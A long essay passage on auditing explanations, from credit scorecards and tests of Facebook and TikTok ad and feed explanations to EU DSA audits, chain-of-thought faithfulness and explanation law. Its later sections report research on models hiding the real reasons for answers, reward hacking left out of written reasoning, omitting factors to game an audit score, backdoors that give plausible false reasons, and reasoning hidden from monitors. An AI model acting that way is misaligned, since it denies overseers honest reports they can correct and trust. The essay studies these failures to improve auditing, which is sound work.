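Other work has found that interpretable models can be less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black-box model correctly ranked 91.7 percent of pairs made up of one case with the outcome and one without. An interpretable model that adds up one curve per input ranked 90.0 percent correctly, and a predictor built from SHAP explanations of the black box ranked 89.5 percent correctly. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations reveals almost as much as the interpretable model would have, but concedes that an unfaithful explanation might predict well for the wrong reasons.

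The figures can also be read in Rudin's favour. The lender would lose 1.7 points by using the interpretable model, but every letter could then state exactly how the decision was made. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the money at stake and on the data. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts larger losses when very many inputs are related in complicated ways, but lists loan approval among the decisions that may justify some loss.

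Interpretable models can also take more work to build. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) accepts that they can often match black boxes, but only if specialists build a lot of their knowledge into them. A bank that already employs credit analysts is better placed to do this than a start-up that buys its model.

Trade secrets are the harder objection, because competitors could read a published scorecard and applicants might learn which answers earn points. But a model can be interpretable without being public, as the title of *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* suggests. The lender could show its scorecard to the auditor under a confidentiality agreement and tell each applicant only where she lost points. Secrecy also protects a simple model less than it might seem to, because anyone who could obtain exact scores for 41 suitably varied applications could solve for all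 forty weights and the constant.

For consumer credit, the interpretable model looks like the better default. Proofs make more sense for systems that read images or long texts, where nobody has a scorecard of similar accuracy. An auditor would still have to confirm that the lender uses the scorecard it published. She could add up the points for a sample of real decisions and check whether the results match the lender's.

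## Field audits of the explanations online platforms give

Social media platforms rank posts and advertisements with private models that they change often, so an outsider cannot recompute the ranking. But anyone can open an account or buy an ad, and many platforms give a reason for what they show, often behind a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?". An auditor who controls the account or the ad knows some of the facts behind what was shown and can check the stated reason against them.

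*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) studied Google's Ad Settings, a page that showed people what Google had inferred about their interests. It calls such a page opaque if some browsing significantly changes the ads a person gets but does not change the page. One example is enough to show opacity, but full transparency is much harder to check because interests overlap. If the page lists running and the ads are for diets, the auditor cannot tell whether Google has hidden an inferred interest in diets or expects runners to be interested in diets.

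### Facebook's reasons for showing an ad

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) tested Facebook's ad explanations by buying ads. Facebook first infers attributes of its users, such as an interest in electronic music. Advertisers then choose which attributes to target, and an auction matches ads to people. Facebook's explanations covered only the advertiser's choices, so researchers who placed an ad knew exactly what a full explanation would contain.

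The researchers recruited 35 people, mainly colleagues and relatives, and gave them a browser extension that recorded the Facebook ads they saw and the explanations for them. The extension recorded 26,173 different ads. The researchers then ran 135 campaigns of their own, advertising holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice to the same people. They usually bid €25 per thousand views to win the auctions, although Facebook suggested €7 to €8. Ninety-six campaigns reached at least one volunteer, and the researchers collected 254 explanations from 14 people.

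Most explanations had a definite part ("One reason you're seeing this ad...") and a tentative part ("There may be other reasons..."). Andreou and colleagues call an explanation incorrect if the definite part includes an attribute the advertiser did not choose, and misleading if only the tentative part does. A complete explanation lists every chosen attribute that applies to the user.

Facebook's explanations were incomplete. In 79 campaigns, the researchers chose two or three attributes that every recipient had, and each explanation gave only one. In the 23 campaigns with two attributes of the same type, it was always the one that more Facebook users had. For an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation gave video games. If Facebook had picked at random, the chance of getting the more common attribute in all 23 campaigns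 would be about one in eight million. Andreou and colleagues say only that their results suggest Facebook always gives the more common attribute, since a rule that usually favours common attributes would fit too.

The most common attribute is also the least informative. Andreou and colleagues point out that an advertiser could hide a sensitive targeting choice by adding an attribute that almost everybody has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device. In three campaigns, the researchers also excluded people with a particular attribute, and none of the explanations mentioned the exclusion.

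Some explanations were misleading as well. In 65 campaigns the researchers set no location, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people who lived where the user was. Andreou and colleagues suspect that Facebook's software filled in the location automatically and do not believe Facebook meant to mislead anyone.

Thirty-five acquaintances are a poor sample of Facebook's users, so the study shows that these faults existed but not how common they were.

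The researchers also found an inconsistency in Facebook's disclosures without needing to run ad campaigns. Its Ad Preferences page listed the attributes it had inferred about each user, but for 24 of the volunteers, the ad explanations mentioned a total of 205 attributes that never appeared on that page.

Facebook has since changed the notice. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) describes an "Advertiser Choices" section, which lists the advertiser's targeting, and a "Your activity" section, which Facebook's parent company, Meta, added in 2023. "Your activity" is produced by machine-learning models similar to those that help decide who gets an ad. Researchers can still check "Advertiser Choices" by buying ads, but "Your activity" is about Meta's own ranking, which advertisers don't know. To test that section, an auditor would need accounts whose activity she controls.

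### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts, known as sock puppets, to test TikTok, which had started to explain why it recommended particular videos. Some accounts liked videos, shared them or followed their creators, and others did none of this. The researchers compared TikTok's explanations with the accounts' behaviour and with data about the videos.

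TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of all the videos it recommended to one account that had never posted a comment. The reason is false however "similar" is defined. The comparison does not show how the error arose. TikTok's software might have confused two kinds of activity or attached stock phrases without checking them.

Other reasons were harder to fault. Every explanation included generic ones, such as "This video is popular in your country". An auditor can look up how often people have played a video, but TikTok could call almost any number popular. A reason given for every video also cannot explain why a user was shown one video rather than another.

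Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Checkbox* that the explanatory features had disappeared by the time of writing, so nobody can now repeat the study to see whether TikTok corrected the fault.

### Whether the test account's history is what the auditor thinks

The method depends on the auditor knowing what the account has done. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) found a problem with this requirement when they repeated earlier studies of what drives TikTok's recommendations for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. In January and February 2025 they ran pairs of accounts on TikTok's website. The two accounts in a pair differed in one respect, such as whether they liked certain videos. Each account went through 250 videos per session, normally for four sessions.

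Afterwards, the researchers used European data protection law to request the records TikTok held on the accounts. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website. The researchers had found that watching a video for longer influenced recommendations more than following its creator, whereas the earlier studies had found the reverse. They warn that the missing records may have biased this comparison.

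If an account likes fifty cat videos and TikTok never gives this as a reason, the explanation may be incomplete, or TikTok may not have registered the likes. But lost records would not explain why TikTok cites comments nobody made, so Mousavi and colleagues' main example still holds.

Plausible reasons are the hardest to test. TikTok may say that it recommended a cat video because the account liked similar ones. Even if the account did like some, TikTok might have recommended the video anyway. An auditor could test this by running a second account that behaves identically except for the likes. But Mosnar and colleagues found that even accounts with identical behaviour got very different videos. Measured by shared hashtags, the average similarity between two such feeds was about 10 percent, compared with 35 percent in one of the earlier studies. Among control accounts with the same setup,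 it ranged from 2 to 28 percent. A similarity of 5 percent between the account with likes and the account without them would therefore not show that the likes had any effect. The auditor would need many pairs, and even then she would learn only whether likes matter on average, not whether they caused this recommendation.

The choice of measure also affects the results. When Mosnar and colleagues compared accounts in different countries, location had a strong effect if they measured the proportion of hashtags two videos shared, but a much weaker effect if they counted videos with one matching hashtag as similar.

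Running many accounts takes a lot of work. The replication took about nine person-months. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it finished. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a test-account audit of how TikTok advertises to minors, covered four topics in one location for ten days, with people monitoring the accounts throughout. Each simulated teenager had a new account and a single interest, unlike real teenagers, who have several interests and often years of history.

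*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) extends the method to TikTok's mobile app, where Mosnar and colleagues found that TikTok records likes and follows as expected. It examines the "Not Interested" button, which users say fails to stop unwanted videos. The button implies a promise about future videos, which is easier to test than a reason for something TikTok has already done, because an auditor can press the button on some accounts but not on others and count the unwanted videos that follow.

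### What paid auditors tested

Paid auditors can work from inside the platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to commission an independent audit every year, and Zornetta (2026) describes these auditors as a key element of the law's approach to transparency. Among other things, they check the platforms' explanations of ranking, which must set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. According to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), 19 providers published their first audit reports at the end of 2024.

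Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, and Solarova and colleagues compared how the auditors tested recommender systems in that first round.

| Platform | What the auditor did |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Looked at a description of the system and a sample of changes, and confirmed that users could easily reach the controls |
| Pinterest | Read documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
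| Snap | Checked whether a sample of systems had gone through the company's own testing and approval |
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the user's options |
| TikTok | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the audit period |
| X | Did not carry out its planned substantive testing, for lack of resources |

YouTube's auditor came closest to testing behaviour, and Chapman recommends that others copy the approach. But a before-and-after test shows only that the user's options have some effect, not that the criteria YouTube publishes are the ones that matter most. None of these tests, as the two comparisons describe them, checked the stated ranking factors against the real ones. Chapman found no discussion of the weights given to different signals, which an auditor would need to judge their relative importance. Solarova and colleagues could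 read only the public versions of the reports, so confidential annexes may contain more.

The next report on X, an audit by the accounting firm BDO, covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 and describes its procedures in enough detail to follow (X, 2025). To test the claim about ranking criteria, BDO questioned someone at X, whose name or role the public version omits. It then confirmed that X's public documentation listed the most significant criteria and gave reasons for their relative importance. BDO's conclusion was "Positive". As the report describes them, these steps would have produced the same result if X had listed the wrong criteria.

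BDO audited ads in much the same way, inspecting a sample and confirming that users could open information about the main targeting parameters. Facebook's 2018 notice might well have passed this check, even though it revealed only one of the advertiser's choices. BDO's overall opinion on X was negative, but for an unrelated reason. The European Commission was already investigating X's compliance with ten provisions, so BDO could not test them.

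The platforms also influence the standard that auditors apply. According to BDO's report, X is responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks where necessary. In the first round, TikTok defined its main parameters as "broad categories of signals", and Snap as the primary factors determining the output, while Google and X left the term undefined. Broader categories make a statement harder to prove false, since "your activity", for example, would cover likes, comments and time spent on a video.

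A platform may look worse because its auditor is frank. KPMG admitted that it could not assess all the changes to TikTok's recommender systems and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. EY gave Facebook and Instagram positive conclusions after confirming that the controls existed and were easy to reach. Solarova and colleagues found EY's two reports nearly identical. Differences between the conclusions therefore reflect the auditors' methods as much as the platforms.

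The same caution applies to trends. KPMG (2026) calculates that positive opinions rose from 72 to 79 percent between the first and second rounds, while negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 percent. Platforms may have corrected faults, but the percentages do not show whether the tests became more demanding. Auditors sometimes ask for changes in this area. The contents of Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) include a recommendation on the transparency of recommender systems.

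Solarova and colleagues want these audits to include test accounts. For example, they suggest checking the ban on profiling minors for advertising by running teenage and young adult accounts with the same interests for 20 days. If the teenage accounts do not get significantly fewer ads related to their interests, the auditor would conclude that the platform is profiling minors. That inference is unsafe because a test with too few accounts will often find no significant difference even when one exists. It would be better to compare teenage accounts with each other. If those that watch gaming videos get more gaming ads than those that watch beauty videos, and the ads do not simply match the video on screen, the platform is probably using the accounts' histories.

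A paid auditor could run such tests under better conditions than an outsider. The platform could agree not to ban her accounts, and she could check its logs to see which likes and comments it had recorded. She could also remove one published factor at a time from a copy of the ranking system and measure how much the recommendations change. She could then rank the factors by their effect and compare her ranking with the one the platform gives its users.

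## When a language model explains itself

TikTok's stated reasons were short standard phrases. A language model can write a new explanation for every decision, in full sentences and with details from the case. Suppose the lender replaces its decision trees with a language model that reads the whole application. The model outputs "refuse" with the explanation that an income of €28,000 leaves too little for repayments on top of the applicant's existing debts.

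LIME and SHAP get their numbers by running the lender's model on altered applications, but the sentence about income need not come from any calculation about the decision. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learned this partly from texts in which lenders refuse people because of income and debt, so it could write the same sentence even if the postcode had been the deciding factor. Developers also train models to produce answers that score well, and if the scoring covers the explanation, the model may learn to write more convincing reasons instead of truer ones.

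### Reasons written before and after the answer

If a model writes "refuse" before it writes its reasons, those reasons cannot have influenced the decision. They may still be correct, but only as an after-the-fact account of it.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. This reasoning becomes part of the input from which the model produces the answer, so it can change the outcome, but it may not. The first line of the file may already determine a refusal, even if the model then writes 500 words of reasoning that lead to it. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much answers depended on the written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and found that the dependence varied widely from task to task.

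Some of that variation probably comes from how much the model needs to write out its reasoning. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that Google DeepMind researchers found chains of thought more faithful when the model needed them to complete the task. A model may have to write down intermediate results to do a long calculation, but it probably doesn't have to do so to refuse a routine loan application.

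An outside auditor may be unable to edit the chain of thought, or even to see it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compared the company's models with outside models that give access to the full text. If a provider shows only a summary, the summary can leave things out, just as the chain of thought itself can.

### Changing one fact and reading the explanation

The basic test of a written explanation requires only query access to the model and adds one step to the matched pairs described earlier. The auditor changes one fact, compares the decisions, and then checks whether the original explanation mentioned that fact. For the postcode, this test has four possible results.

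| | Explanation cites the postcode | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision changes** | The explanation passes | The explanation omits something that mattered |
| **Decision stays the same** | The explanation may overstate the postcode | The explanation passes |

The lower left result is ambiguous because another fact may have been enough for a refusal on its own, as with the applicant who had both a missed payment and a bankruptcy. Language models also often give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should resubmit the unchanged application several times to find out how often the decision changes anyway. She also has to read the explanation rather than just search it for the word "postcode", since that word also appears in "the postcode did not affect this decision".

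In 2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, made well known a way to test whether models' explanations mention the biases that affect their answers. In one version, the researchers showed a model example questions in which the right answer was always option A, then asked it a new question. Biases like this lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the bias, and the rest gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

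Those models had little training in reasoning before they answered. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on models that had much more. The researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint more than 99 percent of the time, but in most settings their chains of thought mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

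### How recent models score

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, tested five newer models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. They avoided the problem of interpreting prose by asking for numbers. After answering a question, the model rated how much each factor in it had influenced the answer, from 0 to 1. The researchers then replaced each factor three times and recorded the share of replacements that changed the answer. If *p*<sub>j</sub> is the model's rating for factor *j*, *D*<sub>j</sub> the measured share and *m* the number of factors, the score is

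$$1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(p_j-D_j\bigr)^2$$

A perfect report scores 1. The researchers used 200 problems of each of four types.

| Model | Questions about social stereotypes | School maths | Reading several paragraphs | Yes-or-no questions with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.694 | 0.962 | 0.770 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.707 | 0.965 | 0.770 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.748 | 0.974 | 0.857 | 0.325 |
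| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.694 | 0.971 | 0.764 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.702 | 0.954 | 0.754 | 0.463 |

These scores are less impressive than they look. A model that rated every factor 0.5, regardless of the question, would never be off by more than 0.5, so it would score at least 0.75. All five models scored below 0.75 on the stereotype questions, and four did on the yes-or-no questions. The maths scores are high, but school problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a model that rated every number as important would also score well.

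Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered that a text did not provide the requested figure and credited a single paragraph. Removing any of the ten paragraphs changed the answer, so its explanation scored 0.10. But the researchers compared answers as exact text, so rewording "not provided" as "not stated" would have counted as a change.

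In another example, Helen did badly on maths questions in an interview and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at maths. Its explanation gave gender no influence, yet the answer changed when the researchers altered that factor. They treat this as the suppression of a demographic factor. But their method for such questions swaps the two people's characteristics. If that meant swapping the names, Helen became the one who did well, and a fair reader would have changed the answer too. To test a loan decision for bias, an auditor has to change the applicant's sex without changing the applicant's record.

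The score also depends on how the auditor divides the input. When Zhang and colleagues merged the five factors in the stereotype questions into two broad groups, the average score rose from 0.709 to 0.794, although the models' answers and original ratings had not changed. A provider that reports on "personal circumstances" instead of age, sex and postcode could look more faithful in the same way.

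### Why checking only the stated reasons rewards omission

The paper is mainly about which factors an auditor should check when she can't check them all. Zhang and colleagues show that starting with the ones the model calls important gives the model an incentive to leave factors out, if something rewards it for a good score.

The incentive comes from measurement error. Suppose a factor's true influence is Δ, meaning that a random replacement changes the decision with probability Δ. The auditor estimates this from *n* replacements. If she checks a factor that the model rated *p*, the expected penalty is

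$$(p-\Delta)^2+\frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}$$

The first part penalizes a false rating. The second comes from chance variation in the auditor's estimate, and it applies even when the model's rating is true.

A loan decision might depend on income, debts, years in the job and postcode, each with an influence of 0.8. The auditor can check one factor per application, with three replacements. A truthful model rates all four at 0.8 and has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.053, because three trials can never give exactly 0.8. If the auditor checks only factors rated above zero, a model that rates everything at zero is never checked and receives no penalty.

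If the auditor picks factors at random, the silent model's expected loss is 0.64 + 0.053, or 0.693. She doesn't need to make every check random. If she assigns 10 percent of her checks regardless of the report and the other 90 percent in proportion to the ratings, the silent model faces a check on one application in ten.

| How the auditor chooses | Penalty for truthful ratings | Penalty for rating everything 0 |
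|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 0.053 | **0** |
| At random | **0.053** | 0.693 |
| 90 percent by ratings, 10 percent at random | **0.053** | 0.069 |

The break-even share of random checks in this example is 0.053 / 0.693, or 7.7 percent. This share depends on the factors. If each had an influence of 0.5, it would be 25 percent, so a 10 percent share would not be enough. Weak influences need more random checks because the penalty for denying them is smaller relative to the penalty that chance variation adds.

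A lender would be more likely to hide one embarrassing factor than all of them. In the example, a model that rates the postcode at zero and the other factors truthfully gets a penalty of 0.053 under proportional checks, the same as a fully truthful model. With 10 percent random checks, its penalty rises to 0.069. Honesty then gets the lower penalty, but a difference of 0.016 would hardly influence a lender that faces a discrimination lawsuit. To deter that lender, the penalty for a proven omission would have to be much larger than the score provides.

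Zhang and colleagues first tested the theory on a simulated agent that always picked the ratings with the best expected score. The simulation used influences measured in 4,000 model answers. Under proportional checks, the agent rated 36.9 percent of all factors at zero even though they had influenced the answers. The other 63.1 percent apparently had no influence, so the agent seems to have hidden every factor that did. When it received a bonus for every factor reported, the agent claimed influence for factors that had none. When 10 percent of the checks were independent of the report, about 98 percent of its ratings were truthful. Two other scoring formulas gave much the same result.

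The evidence from the five real models is weaker. When the researchers gave them a list of possible reports with the expected reward next to each, the models nearly always chose to stay silent under proportional checks and to tell the truth under random ones. But the instructions told them to pick the highest reward shown, so this demonstrates little more than an ability to find the largest number. When the models had only a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less. In repeated rounds with feedback, they did omit more under proportional checks, and this was clearest in the two strongest models.

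Current models rarely work out for themselves that omitting factors from an explanation can raise its score. A developer who used these scores in training could still teach models to omit factors, since training reinforces whatever scores well. Keeping some checks random takes the auditor no extra work, so it seems worth doing.

### Using explanations to catch a tampered model

An explanation that doesn't match the model's decision can still be useful, because the mismatch may reveal that something is wrong. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, applied this idea to language models that sort texts, for example into positive and negative reviews. A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally until a text contains a secret trigger, such as a rare word, and then gives the label the attacker wants.

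Their first method asks the model for a label and a short summary of its reasons, then measures how much of the summary's wording comes from the text. For example, a review might call a film's plot thin and its acting poor. If a trigger makes the model label the review positive, the summary may praise a "warm, uplifting story", words that don't appear in the review. The auditor sets the alarm threshold using 256 untampered examples and doesn't need to know the trigger.

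Liu and Zou planted four kinds of backdoor in two small open models across five datasets. The attacks worked at least 98.7 percent of the time without screening. Screening cut that to at most 1.9 percent on four of the datasets, and it wrongly flagged no more than 3.7 percent of normal texts. It did worse on news articles, where half of the attacks of one kind still succeeded on one of the models.

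The researchers then trained one of the models to give plausible, text-based reasons for its false labels. When they allowed the auditor to flag 10 percent of normal articles, between 69 and 92 percent of these attacks got past the first method. A second method asks the model to quote its evidence, then has it label the quote alone, the article without the quote, and separate parts of the article. If the quote supports the label, the model should give the same label when it sees only the quote. The second method reduced successful attacks to between 46 and 63 percent, still far too many for an automatic filter.

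Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates". They found a strong signal for whether an explanation draws on the text and a partial one for whether the cited text supports the label. They consider it an open problem to show that the cited text caused the decision. Their second method also relies on the tampered model to check itself. For the lender's letters, an auditor could easily confirm that the applicant's file contains an income of €28,000, but would find it much harder to confirm that the model refused her because of it.

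### Training that changes what the model writes

Training can also teach a model to hide its reasons. Models in training sometimes find a way to earn a reward without doing the task, called a reward hack, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. If the training also discourages the model from writing about these hacks, the model may keep using them but stop mentioning them.

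Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes such a case in a small run that was not part of any production model. Training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61 percent, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more common. Someone who audited only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

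Google also did a similar run without that pressure, and talk of shortcuts stayed about the same throughout. The pressure therefore probably caused the silence, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Developers can also train against written reasoning by accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, recounts cases of this in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It warns that later models could inherit disguised reasoning if developers train them on text from affected models.

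Unfaithful reasoning can also appear when training doesn't penalise the content of the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training with a common penalty that keeps a model's text close to what it would have written before that training. The model learned to take shortcuts while its chain of thought described solving the problem properly. One plausible reason is that the penalty discouraged changes to how the reasoning sounded, while the shortcut still earned more reward.

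Training can also make a model's reasoning more revealing. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report a method that rewards chains of thought for carrying information about the model's output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing through earlier training, and all three improved. But reasoning can predict an answer without having produced it, so an auditor would still need to change facts in the file and rerun the model.

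These cases give an auditor a good reason to ask how a developer trained the model. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to publish tests of how faithful their models' reasoning is and, other things being equal, not to train that reasoning to "look nice". A chain of thought that looks tidy and contains no admissions may result from such training.

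### Reasoning that the model does not write down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, described reading a model's written reasoning as a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile way to monitor it. Later evidence supports both parts of that judgement. OpenAI found that monitors do far better when they read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning makes monitoring easier. *Monitoring monitorability* adds that it helps further to ask the model follow-up questions and give the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies.

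However, the reasoning is becoming less reliable as a record. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties on which monitoring depends are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening faster than they expected.

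Models can now do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Most loan decisions are probably easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so a model like this could decide on a loan without using its chain of thought. Google DeepMind's finding suggests that the chain of thought is less likely to be faithful in such cases.

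AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models do this in ordinary use. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented the lack of this ability as reassuring. This ability does not simply increase with each new model. Cheng points out that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody noticed at its release because the test did not yet exist.

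Both trends may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links unwritten reasoning to better prediction of text, the basic skill that developers try to improve. It also finds that further training by reward and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve.

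### Reading the model's activations

If the model's written explanation is unreliable, an auditor with white-box access could look at its activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an application. Tools that read activations can sometimes show that a written reason is false. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. When asked how it did this, the model described carrying the one. The researchers found that one set of units had estimated the sum while another had worked out the last digit.

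That example was a sum of two numbers. The researchers said that tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took them hours and captured only part of the computation, whereas a loan file may run to thousands of words.

The small classifier that Casper and colleagues suggested is simpler, but it would find the postcode whether or not the model used it, because the postcode is in the file. To find out whether the model used it, the auditor would have to alter the activations that carry the postcode and see whether the decision changed. Even then, she might miss a second place where the network stores the same information. AISI judges that no other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

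An auditor can test the postcode more quickly by editing the file and running the model again, which needs no access to the activations. Activation tools could be more useful for things the auditor can't cleanly edit, such as an impression of the applicant's ethnicity that the model forms from the way she writes. If altering that impression inside the network turned a refusal into an approval, the auditor would have strong evidence against a letter that mentioned only income.

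## What laws and agreements ask auditors to check

The law determines whether anyone has to run such tests on a refusal letter. Several rules in Europe and the United States require organisations to explain automated decisions, but few require an outsider to check whether the explanation is true.

| Rule | Who explains what, and to whom | Who checks that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 15 | The organisation behind a fully automated decision tells the person how it used her data | A data protection authority or court, usually after a complaint |
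| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The maker of a high-risk system tells the organisation that uses it how to interpret the output | For credit models, the maker itself, though authorities can inspect |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system tells the person what part it played in the decision | Nobody routinely |
| US credit law | The lender tells the refused applicant its main reasons | Government examiners, at some lenders |
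| New York City's hiring law | The employer tells candidates what its software assesses | Nobody; the outside auditor checks something else |

### The EU court's ruling on credit scores

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not provided this information. The city authority in Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had done enough. The customer appealed, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*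 (C-203/22).

On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula does not meet this duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as "with €6,000 more income you would have got the loan", which might therefore satisfy the Court. An auditor could test that statement with one query.

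The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the legal duty. In the earlier two-flag example, one version of SHAP gave income half the credit for a decision the model had based only on the postcode. A lender that gave this attribution as its explanation would have trouble arguing that it had described the procedure it actually applied.

The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot impose a general rule that trade secrets take priority, as Austrian law had done.

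An independent body may therefore see a lender's model, but only to decide what the applicant may read, which it can do without testing whether the lender's account is true. Data protection authorities have separate powers to carry out audits and demand information, and could use them to run the model, but nothing obliges them to do so before somebody complains. The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, had wanted people to get enough information to verify for themselves that the stated method led to the result.

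The right covers only fully automated decisions, but the Court interprets this broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Applicants can therefore still exercise the right when a lender draws strongly on a score it bought from an agency.

### The two duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the builder of such a system must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output, and must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. The article does not entitle applicants who are refused credit to any of this information, and a lender that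 built its own model would be writing the instructions for itself.

Builders of credit models also assess their own compliance. The Act requires a check by an outside body mainly for certain biometric systems, such as some facial recognition systems. National authorities can demand the documentation for any high-risk system and, as a last resort, its source code.

Under Article 86, an applicant can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system's output for a decision that seriously affects her. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give her that right. It therefore adds most when a loan officer made the final decision with the model's help, since the GDPR right may then not apply. Article 86 does not require an audit, and a lender could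 probably satisfy it with a general description of how its staff use the score.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to have kept the August 2026 date, so the right formally exists already. However, the provisions that define a high-risk system were also postponed, so a lender could argue that its model does not count as one until December 2027.

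### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify the applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough. The official interpretation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore give "length of employment" as a reason without saying how many years would have been enough.

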